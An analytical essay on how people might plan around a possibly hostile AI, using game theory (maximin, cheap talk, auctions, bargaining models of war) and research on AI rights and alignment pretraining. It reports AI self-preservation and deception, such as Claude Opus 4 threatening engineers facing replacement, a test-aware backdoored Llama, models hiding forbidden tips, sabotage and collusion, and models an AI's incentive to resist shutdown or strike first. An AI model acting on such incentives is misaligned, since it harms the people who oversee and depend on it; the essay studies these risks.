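A buyer who can't verify that a shop has no file on her still has to decide how to deal with its AI. She can weigh the odds, as she did when she visited any shop with more than a one-in-four chance of being honest. Or she can treat the AI as an adversary and choose the plan that leaves her best off if it does her as much harm as it can.

### The case for assuming the worst

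Developers can't look up an AI's goals, because nobody wrote them down. Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes making a model as "growing it" in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Developers infer a model's goals from what it does on the tasks they give it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that such auditing "is starting to get really hard" and that researchers would need new techniques to keep up.

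More tests of the same kind may not help. In *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers built a version of Llama 3 that behaves like a well-aligned model when it detects signs of a test and follows a different policy otherwise. Standard tests, which look only at a model's answers, couldn't tell it from the well-aligned one. Because the researchers designed it to do this, their result doesn't show how common such models are.

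The alternative is interpretability research, which examines the calculations inside a model. According to *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025), this work takes a lot of labour and doesn't yet scale well to leading models. Many of its methods also produce plausible explanations of a model without strong evidence that they are true. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends interpretability research as one useful safeguard among several.

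Not knowing an AI's goals is no evidence that they are hostile. The argument for planning as if they were is that such a plan can guarantee a minimum result whatever the goals are. A maximin plan has the best worst-case result of any plan. The guard with two rooms has one that limits her average loss to 0.75 a night whatever the thief does, so she doesn't need to know what he wants. In a two-player zero-sum game, a competent opponent can also make her lose at least that much on average, so no other plan could guarantee her a smaller loss.

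*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that we can't ignore rare failures when planning for a very capable AI whose goals conflict with ours, because it would look for the cases in which our plans fail. By contrast, programmers use Quicksort, a method of sorting lists that is very slow in a few cases, because those cases seldom come up by chance.

A buyer can treat a seller's AI as an adversary on price without knowing what is inside the model, because the seller's interests already oppose hers. But both sides want a sale, and the worst the AI could do is refuse one. That would leave her with a payoff of 0 whatever she did, so the maximin rule can't help her choose between plans. She does better to plan for a seller who wants the highest price than for one who wants to harm her.

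### What an opponent's words are worth

If the AI cared only about its owner's profit, the buyer would learn nothing by asking whether it has her file, because it would say no either way. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending them and the listener can't verify them.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) examines how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the two sides' interests partly differ. It finds that the better-informed side reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose machines come in sizes from 0 to 100. The AI knows which size a buyer needs, but she knows only that all sizes are equally likely. She wants the size she needs, while the AI's owner wants her to buy one 10 larger. If she believed the AI's number, the AI would add 10 to the true size. If she then subtracted 10 from every answer,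 it would add 20, so she can't trust any exact number.

She can trust a vaguer answer. Suppose the AI says "small" if she needs a size below 30 and "large" otherwise, and she then buys the middle of the range, 15 or 65. If she needs exactly 30, the AI wants her to buy 40, which is 25 away from both. If she needs less than 30, the AI prefers 15, and if she needs more, it prefers 65, so it has no reason to lie. If the owner wanted her to buy a machine only 2 too large, the AI could credibly tell her which of five ranges her size was in. If he wanted one 25 or more too large, it couldn't credibly tell her anything.

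When interests are fully opposed, as in a zero-sum game, a listener does no better than if she had ignored everything the speaker said, according to Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*, Massachusetts Institute of Technology). An AI's assurance that it is on her side doesn't help her either, because a hostile AI would say the same thing.

But even a greedy seller can be useful when he has no stake in the answer. Wolitzky gives an example of a seller who earns the same from either of two goods, and a buyer who wants at most one. The seller has no reason to mislead her about which she would value more. If he tells her, the chance that she buys rises from one half to two thirds, and both are better off on average.

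These results assume that a speaker loses nothing by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places this case, called cheap talk, at one extreme and verifiable statements, which a speaker can withhold but not fake, at the other. An AI trained to be honest may fall somewhere between the two. But in the insider-trading tests, models that used the forbidden tip hid this about nine times in ten. A buyer also can't see how the shop's AI was trained or what its owner told it to say.

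### One chance in four

Suppose that relying on an AI's advice gains you 10 if the AI is cooperative and loses you 30 if it is hostile, while ignoring the advice leaves you with 0. If *p* is the chance that it is hostile, relying on it is worth

10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 10 − 40*p*

on average, so relying pays if *p* is below one in four. The maximin rule looks only at the worst results, which are −30 and 0, and rejects the advice at any chance above zero. If the chance of hostility is 1 percent, it turns down an average gain of 9.6.

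You may also have the option of relying on an AI only a little. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a hospital that decides how much patient data to show an AI that may be helpful or hostile. In one example, the hospital knows that 40 percent of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, treating one who doesn't scores −1, and not treating a patient scores 0. Without the AI, the hospital treats nobody, because treating everyone would average −0.2.

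Suppose the hospital gives the AI a fact about each patient that divides them into groups of 40 and 60 percent, and asks how many in each group need treatment. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need it. A helpful AI reports this, and the hospital averages 0.4. A hostile AI could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment but two thirds of the larger group do. This matches the hospital's overall figure of 40 percent, so the hospital can't detect the lie and treats the whole larger group. None of them need it, and the hospital averages −0.6.

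The hospital can limit the damage by choosing a fact that singles out just under 20 percent of patients. At best it then averages about 0.2, and at worst about −0.2. The AI can't persuade it to treat the other 80 percent, because at least half of them would have to need treatment, which would contradict the known total. Fudenberg and Liang weigh the worst and best results by a number that the hospital can read as the chance that the AI is hostile:

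| Chance that the AI is hostile | Fact that singles out 40% | Fact that singles out just under 20% | No data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0 |

The fuller data is best if the chance of hostility is below one third, the limited data if it is between one third and one half, and no data if it is above one half. These averages are rough because the best case also assumes that the fact is perfectly informative, and the worst case assumes that the truth makes the lie as harmful as possible.

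### When the worst case is the right guide

The one-in-four threshold suits someone who can lose 30 and carry on. Later gains can't make up for an irreversible loss, and someone who takes a 1 percent risk of ruin 100 times has a 63 percent chance of being ruined. Weighing the odds can account for this by counting the full size of the loss. With a gain of 10 and a loss of *L*, relying on the AI is worthwhile only if *p*, the chance that it is hostile, is below 10/(10 + *L*). If *L* is 100,000, that is about 1 in 10,000. Nobody can currently show that the chance is so low for a very capable AI, so weighing the odds leads to the same refusal to rely on it as the maximin rule.

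The maximin rule is also easier to defend if you don't know *p*. Suppose the evidence suggests only that *p* is between 0.1 and 0.4. Relying on the AI is then worth between 6 and −6 on average, which doesn't settle whether to do it. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formal basis for a compromise, in which you judge each choice by the least favourable probability you find credible. Here that gives −6, so you refuse. If the credible range were 0.05 to 0.2, it would give 2, so you would rely on the AI. Unlike the plain maximin rule, this approach lets evidence of good behaviour change the decision.

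An opponent that adapts can make past evidence misleading. An AI might give good advice on 99 small matters so that you will trust it on the hundredth, where you could lose a great deal. From its past failures, you would then estimate that *p* is tiny just when it is close to 1. But a long record is a good guide to the future behaviour of a program that makes mistakes at random.

People's decisions can also affect the chance of hostility. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people choose between trusting a very capable AI and acting against it first, while the AI chooses between cooperating and fighting. If people trust it, the AI cooperates as long as it expects to gain less from fighting than from peace. People could therefore lower *p* by making peace more valuable to the AI or a fight less likely to succeed.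 The paper gives only qualitative payoffs, such as "high" and "very low", so it doesn't give a numerical threshold like one in four.

The most serious objection to planning for the worst is that it may leave no acceptable plan against a far more capable opponent. In the example, ignoring the advice is safe only because a hostile AI can't harm someone who ignores it. If it could cause the loss of 30 anyway, relying on it and ignoring it would have the same worst result, and the maximin rule would give no reason to refuse. Relying on it would even be better, since you would gain 10 if the AI were cooperative. An adversary that can do anything makes all plans equally bad in the worst case, so the assumption is useful only together with a limit on what the adversary can do. The guard's plan works because the thief can enter only one room a night, and the hospital's works because the AI can't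 contradict hospital records.

### Protections that don't depend on the rule

If a buyer can't trust a parity rule, she can withhold some of her data herself. In the sale, the AI ignores its guess about her unless the guess is right more than 60 percent of the time, so she keeps her average gain of 20 if she holds its accuracy to no more than 60 percent. Shopping without an account and asking only routine questions might be enough.

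But the seller can reward disclosure by taking 1 off the price for anyone who opens her file to the AI. Buyers who value the machine at 60 would otherwise gain nothing, so they accept and pay 59. The AI can then infer that anyone who refuses values the machine at 100, and charge her 100. Buyers who value it at 100 therefore open their files too and pay 99. Buyers' average gain falls from 20 to 1, although each was free to refuse. Withholding data works better if the law forbids such rewards.

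Randomising protects someone from an opponent who wants to predict her next move, as long as she chooses each option with the right probability. A guard who picks a room by tossing a fair coin loses 1.5 a night to a thief who always tries the richer room, twice what she would lose under the maximin plan. She should also use a random number generator to make each night's choice.

She can also use her own AI. In Project Deal, people with the stronger agent got better prices, which suggests that a buyer with an equally good agent would lose less. In complicated cases, people may have little choice but to use AI. After OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, outside investigators had so much evidence that they left much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", Axios reports.

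Relying on her own AI raises the question of *p* again, but she can compare the answers of advisers with different owners. Suppose a machine maker's AI and the installer's AI both earn more if she buys a machine that is too large, and both lose the order if she walks away. She asks each separately what size she needs and orders only if the answers match. If each expects the other to tell the truth, neither gains by exaggerating. The method fails if both exaggerate by the same amount, and two copies of one model might do so without communicating. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a risk for safety schemes that set AIs against each other.

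### An auction in which secrets don't help

Some procedures make extra knowledge worthless. In a sealed second-price auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an AI bids for someone who values a machine at 80. If the highest rival bid is 60, a bid of 80 wins the machine for 60, and no other bid would win it for less. If the highest rival bid is 90, a bid of 80 loses, but winning would mean paying 90, more than the machine is worth to the buyer. The AI should therefore bid 80 whatever the others do, and it would gain nothing by reading their bids.

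In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, reading the others' bids is valuable. Suppose the AI values the item at 80 and has one rival, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In the standard solution, each side bids half its value. Without knowing the rival's bid, the AI bids 40, wins 80 percent of the time and gains 40 when it does, or 32 on average. If it knows the rival's bid, it bids slightly more and always wins. The rival's bids average 25, so the AI gains about 55 on average.

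| The AI's average gain | Doesn't know the rival's bid | Knows the rival's bid |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | 32 | 55 |
| Second-price auction | 32 | 32 |

This protection assumes that each bidder knows what the machine is worth to her. That assumption would fail for an oil field, because rival bids would contain clues about how much oil was there. The protection also works against a greedy bidder but not a malicious one. An AI that knows a human will bid 80 can bid 79, making her pay 79 instead of 60, even though it gains nothing.

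In a sealed second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a seller who knows the bids can gain by lying about them. If the top two bids are 80 and 60, he can tell the winner that the second was 79, and she has no way to know he is lying. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction credible if the seller has no reason to break the rules in ways that no bidder could detect, so this auction is not credible. They quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot.

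Dianat and Freer (2021), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, tested whether people would overcharge when they could. In each of ten rounds, 48 sellers saw two bids. The rules set the price at the lower bid, but sellers could charge the winner any amount up to the higher one. Only 3 sellers never overcharged, 23 always did, and the rest did so sometimes. The average price was 53, compared with 36 when the rules were applied automatically. Bidders protected themselves by bidding about 83 percent of what the item was worth to them, instead of about 100 percent. Yet only 6 sellers charged the winner's full bid every time, and Dianat and Freer conclude that many people dislike breaking rules. An AI that its owner has trained for profit may not share that reluctance.

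In a first-price auction, the winner would notice if the seller charged more than she bid. But *Very Credible Auction* (2026) points out that the seller learns something from her bid. If she bids half her value, a bid of 40 reveals that she values the machine at 80. The seller could then demand 60. She would still gain 20 by accepting, so she is likely to agree unless she has committed herself to refuse. According to *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, even the best first-price auction stops being credible if the seller has private information about his costs, whereas an ascending auction can remain credible.

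In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. Each bidder stays in until the price reaches her value, so reading the others' limits wouldn't help her. Akbarpour and Li show that the seller also has reason not to invent rival bids, because the real bidder may drop out and leave him without a sale. But he runs this risk only if he doesn't know her limit. An AI that has read her file could invent bids up to 79, so this protection depends on the same information restriction that she couldn't trust.

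A single public price protects the buyer in the sale even if the AI has read every file. If the owner must charge everyone the same, his best price is 60, as it was when he didn't know her value, and she keeps her average gain of 20. She can check that he follows the rule by asking other customers what they paid. But personal discounts would let him charge different prices. As before, the protection also disappears if the higher value is 140.

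## What does treating AI as an adversary cost?

A buyer who distrusts a shop's AI may miss a bargain, but the AI won't retaliate. A much more capable AI might react to people's precautions. If it expects people to shut it down, it has a reason to act first, and if they hide their strength, it may start a fight it would otherwise have avoided.

### Why a fight needs an explanation

War is similarly puzzling, because fighting destroys things that both sides want, so both would do better to agree beforehand on the division they expect to end up with. In the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 bargaining model of war, rational sides fight mainly because they have private information or can't commit to keeping a deal. The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this model to humans and AIs of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with ours.

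Suppose humans and the AI are dividing resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If both think the AI would win half the time, each side expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from a fight. Each side therefore accepts any deal that gives it at least 40, so any deal that gives the AI between 40 and 60 avoids a fight.

Now suppose the AI has private reasons to think its chance of winning is 0.75. It expects 65 from fighting, so it demands at least that much. Humans still think its chance is 0.5, so they will concede at most 60. No deal is acceptable to both sides, even though a fight would waste 20.

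| AI's chance of winning, as the AI sees it | As humans see it | Least the AI accepts | Most humans concede | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 65 | 60 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 65 | 85 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 40 | 35 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 15 | 35 | Yes |

A deal is possible as long as the AI's estimate of its chance of winning is no more than 0.2 above the humans' estimate, because the two sides' costs of war add up to a fifth of what they are dividing. In Goldstein's version, war instead destroys a share of the resources. If it destroyed a fifth, an AI that put its chance at 0.75 would demand 60, which is exactly what humans would concede, so the estimates would have to differ slightly more to cause a war.

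The AI in the second row would do at least as well if humans knew what it knows, since they would then concede up to 85. But humans would have little reason to believe the AI's word, because it could make the same claim if it were false, and the AI may be unable to prove it. If its advantage is a flaw in human defences, revealing the flaw as proof would let humans fix it.

Humans may choose to risk a fight even when they suspect the truth. Suppose they think the AI's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.75, and only the AI knows which. If they offer it 65 out of 100, it always accepts and they keep 35. If they offer 40, the weaker AI accepts and they keep 60, while the stronger one fights and leaves them 15 on average. The low offer is better for them because it earns 37.5 on average, even though it leads to a fight half the time.

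Human secrecy can have the same effect. In the fourth row, humans have secretly improved their defences and know that the AI's chance is only 0.25. The AI still thinks its chance is 0.5, so it demands more than the humans will concede. If it had known about the improvement, it would have settled for as little as 15.

A working parity rule would remove the AI's private reasons for confidence, but the two sides could still disagree. Goldstein expects AIs and humans to analyse the same information differently. He also expects both to misjudge AI strength, because test scores don't show how likely an AI is to win a war, and humans and AIs have never fought one. Some humans may assume that AIs will always be docile and so put their own chance of winning at 100%. They would then concede at most 10 to an AI that expects 40 from fighting.

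People who plan for an AI as an adversary can reply that they want to reduce its chance of winning, and the last row of the table supports them. If both sides know that its chance is 0.25, humans keep between 65 and 85 without a fight. Information restrictions may help achieve this, but only if the AI knows how much they weaken it. That is difficult with defences that work only while secret, such as a hidden monitor. Humans could still tell the AI that hidden monitors exist and show it how often they have caught other systems.

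Goldstein also leaves out AIs that are much stronger than humans, since they would lose almost nothing by fighting. An AI that was nearly certain to win without losses would demand nearly everything, and a peaceful deal with it would be little better for humans than defeat. This gives people a reason to restrict AIs before they become that strong.

### Deals that neither side can promise to keep

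Two sides can fight even if they agree on every probability. Suppose humans and an AI divide 100 in each of three rounds, and a fight gives the winner everything from then on. The AI's chance of winning is 0.5 now and will be 0.9 from the second round. If humans fight now and lose 10 through the fighting itself, they expect 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140.

If humans wait, the AI will expect 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 from fighting in the second round, so it will leave them at most 30 of the remaining 200. Even if it gives them all 100 from the first round, they get at most 130. Humans therefore do better to fight now, even though an even split of all three rounds would give each side 150. The AI would gladly promise that split, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

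Goldstein thinks such shifts in power are especially likely with AI, because its abilities grow with computing power and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AIs may come to improve themselves. Some bargains would also shift power, since an AI would become weaker by accepting an off switch and stronger by winning the right to improve itself. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power.

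He also worries that a war with an AI would be hard to limit. Human armies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians because both sides have them. An AI may have neither, so humans would have nothing similar to offer.

His remedies follow from these causes:

- To reduce disagreement about strength, he recommends better measurement of the abilities that matter in a conflict, war games, more interpretability research and AIs that reason more as humans do.
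- To reduce shifts in power, he recommends limiting how fast AIs improve and ruling out self-improvement.
- To make a war easier to limit, he suggests separating civilian AIs from military ones, and perhaps giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica.
- To make peace more valuable, he suggests trade with AIs and a place for them in democratic institutions.

An adversarial planner would agree with much of this. In the example, if humans could keep the AI's chance of winning at 0.5, they would have no reason to fight in the first round. The planner would object to giving the AI territory and political rights, because these would give it resources it could use in a fight. The power-shift argument is also a reason for firm restrictions now, while humans can still impose them.

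### Would legal rights for AIs make peace more likely?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. An AI is its owner's property, so the owner can delete or retrain it at will. An owner whose AI shares 40 percent of his goals has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, and if it did, others would help the owner regain control. Replacing the AI benefits its owner but exposes everyone to the risk that it fights back.

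They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma. "Attack" here covers anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including an ordinary shutdown. The payoffs, humans' first, are:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects the worst.

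A right not to be deleted would help only under some payoffs. Suppose humans may still make the AI work for them but must treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to going to war, which would give it 1,000, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, which would give them 3,000. But if a successful attack by one side alone were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans couldn't give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 themselves. The AI would also doubt that humans would keep granting a right that costs them money.

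Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing power. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so 1,667 trades give each side 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would.

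That calculation gives a trade next year the same value as a trade today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later trades would generally just raise the number of trades required. But if trade has a fixed chance of ending after each exchange, there may be no number of trades that is enough. With a chance of 1 in 100, each side expects about 100 trades, worth 300 in total. Trade is worth more than 5,000 in total only if the chance is below 6 in 10,000 or each trade is worth much more than 3.

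Salib and Goldstein also describe cooperation as the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. Their final payoffs don't support this. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is better only if the chance that the other side attacks is below one half. If it is worth 10,000, that chance must be below five in six. More valuable trade therefore reduces the trust needed but doesn't eliminate it.

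In later models, humans and the AI depend on each other from the start. In one version the dependence is moderate, so peace is worth 3,500 to each. A lone attack is worth only 3,000 to humans but 4,000 to the AI, which can keep much of the infrastructure. The AI therefore attacks, and humans, expecting this, attack too. In another version the AI depends heavily on human workers and equipment. Peace is then worth 4,000 to each side, a lone attack is worth 2,000 to humans and 3,000 to the AI, and war leaves each with 500. The AI now prefers peace if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below two thirds, and humans prefer peace if they think the chance of an AI attack is below 0.8.

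There is some evidence from human conflicts that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a study which found that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. However, neither side in these conflicts could expect the other to become many times more capable within a few years.

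### Objections to trading with an AI

The most obvious problem is enforcement. Humans would write the laws and run the courts, so they could cancel an AI's contracts or tax away its property. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies have secure contracts even though they can't vote, because governments that seized their earnings would lose the benefits of trade. An AI strong enough to defy the courts is a harder case, because its contracts would protect humans only as long as it preferred trade to taking what it wanted.

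The growing gap in power makes this worse. Salib and Goldstein say that trade avoids the problem because both sides gain from it, but the gains must keep exceeding what the stronger side could take by force. They would also deny AIs any right to improve themselves or copy themselves freely, since either could suddenly change the payoffs. Yet in their example humans pay the AI with computing power, which may make it stronger. An adversarial planner would say that such trades help the AI attack later, and would insist on paying it in something else.

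Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI capable enough to manage without humans might still trade with them, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour would give up $500 of work by doing them. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even if the accountant is slower. In the same way, an AI might pay humans to maintain its computers because it has better uses for its own computing time.

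This works only if the AI is short of something that humans don't use much. If it is short of chips, it can give humans food or energy in exchange for their work. But if it is short of energy, which humans also need, keeping them alive uses up its scarcest resource. Salib and Goldstein concede that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply. A planner who treats AI as an adversary therefore shouldn't let peace depend on the AI's needs, which may change without anyone noticing.

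Salib and Goldstein agree with the planner about secrecy by AIs. They would not give AIs broad privacy rights, because an AI could use them to develop new abilities unseen. Humans would then find it harder to estimate the AI's strength, and a peaceful deal would become less likely.

### Promises that an AI would believe

Any deal with an AI depends on whether it believes human promises. Suppose humans offer it 50 of the 100 to give up the means to fight, and it would get nothing if they then broke their word. Fighting is worth 40 to it, so it accepts only if it thinks they are at least 80% likely to keep their promise. If it thinks they are two-thirds likely to keep it, they must offer 60, which is the most they would concede. If it trusts them any less, it will reject every offer they are willing to make.

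Deceiving AIs now might lower that chance for later ones. Developers often test models in invented situations that they present as real, such as the simulated trading firm and the finance team with a forbidden folder. They publish the results, and later models may learn from them that humans mislead AIs when it suits them. An AI that has learned this has a reason to treat an offer of peace as another test. Similarly, Salib and Goldstein argue that rights prevent conflict only if AIs expect humans to keep honouring them.

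An adversarial planner can make a good case for deceiving AIs. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so giving up deception would mean losing much of the evidence about which AIs are dangerous. A sensible AI would also care less about humans' past honesty than about whether humans will still gain from keeping their word when the time comes.

These replies don't require developers to lie about everything. Developers could keep staging tests but reserve specific wording for real offers and never use it falsely. The AI would still need a way to tell whether an offer came from the developer or an imitator. Nobody knows how much a record of using that wording honestly would be worth to a future AI, but developers couldn't easily repair the record once they broke it.

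### Does writing about hostile AI produce hostile AI?

Language models learn from text that includes many stories and warnings about dangerous AI. If a model learns to act like the AIs in that text, the stories and warnings could help produce the behaviour they describe.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only what the training data said about AI. One version had ordinary web text. Another had a filter that removed most discussion of AI. Two others had ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, which described AIs behaving either badly or well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows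 how often the models chose the bad action:

| Training data | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The added stories about bad AIs had a small effect, and no effect on scenarios the documents didn't cover. A model choosing at random between the two actions would score 50 percent, so the first two models had little preference either way. Removing text about AI had a larger, beneficial effect, but the filter also removed neutral discussion, so the hostile stories may not explain the whole difference. The clearest result is that stories about well-behaved AIs helped a great deal, including on scenarios they didn't cover.

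The models were then trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, and the one trained on the good stories did so 9 percent of the time. The model trained on the bad stories throughout now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But bad stories added only near the end of the first stage of training had a lasting harmful effect.

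These models are far smaller than leading models, and the researchers trained each version only once. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than working as an agent for hours. The good stories lowered average scores on standard ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Anthropic has described a similar effect in a commercial model. In tests before its release in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told it might be replaced. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as saying that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In a more cautious technical post, the company said that the model "most likely learned" the behaviour from science fiction, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Anthropic didn't train a comparison model without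 such text, as Tice and colleagues did, so its explanation of the cause is less certain than its account of what reduced the behaviour.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to the blackmail test reduced blackmail but did not improve behaviour on a broader assessment. Training on stories about AIs behaving admirably, and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, helped even though this material didn't resemble the tests. Anthropic found that combining high-quality versions of both could cut such misbehaviour by more than a factor of three.

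Other work suggests that how a model interprets its own behaviour also matters. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that a model's misbehaviour could spread to new situations under realistic training conditions. Ordinary safety training corrected this in conversations but not when the model acted as an agent. The problem disappeared when the researchers used documents to break the association between cheating on a task and being bad in general. The paper also cites Evan Hubinger's worry that the effect could become much worse in models that think of themselves as superhuman, because people write more negatively about superhuman AI.

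Someone who treats AI as an adversary can accept all these results and still plan for the worst, since the plan needn't tell the AI that it is evil. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, friendly text helped more than hostile text hurt, so developers could add friendly text instead of asking people to stop writing warnings. Better training doesn't remove the need for caution either. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in new tests.

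Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Its designers wanted a striking example, so it provides little evidence of how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary work.

Developers could also limit what an AI knows by filtering hostile text out of its training data. Tice and colleagues see a case for removing detailed discussions of how people monitor an AI's reasoning, since these could help it infer when someone is watching. A broader filter would have a larger downside. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that removing predictions of disaster could make AIs less useful for safety research, because a model that has never read how AIs might go wrong would be less able to help people prevent it.
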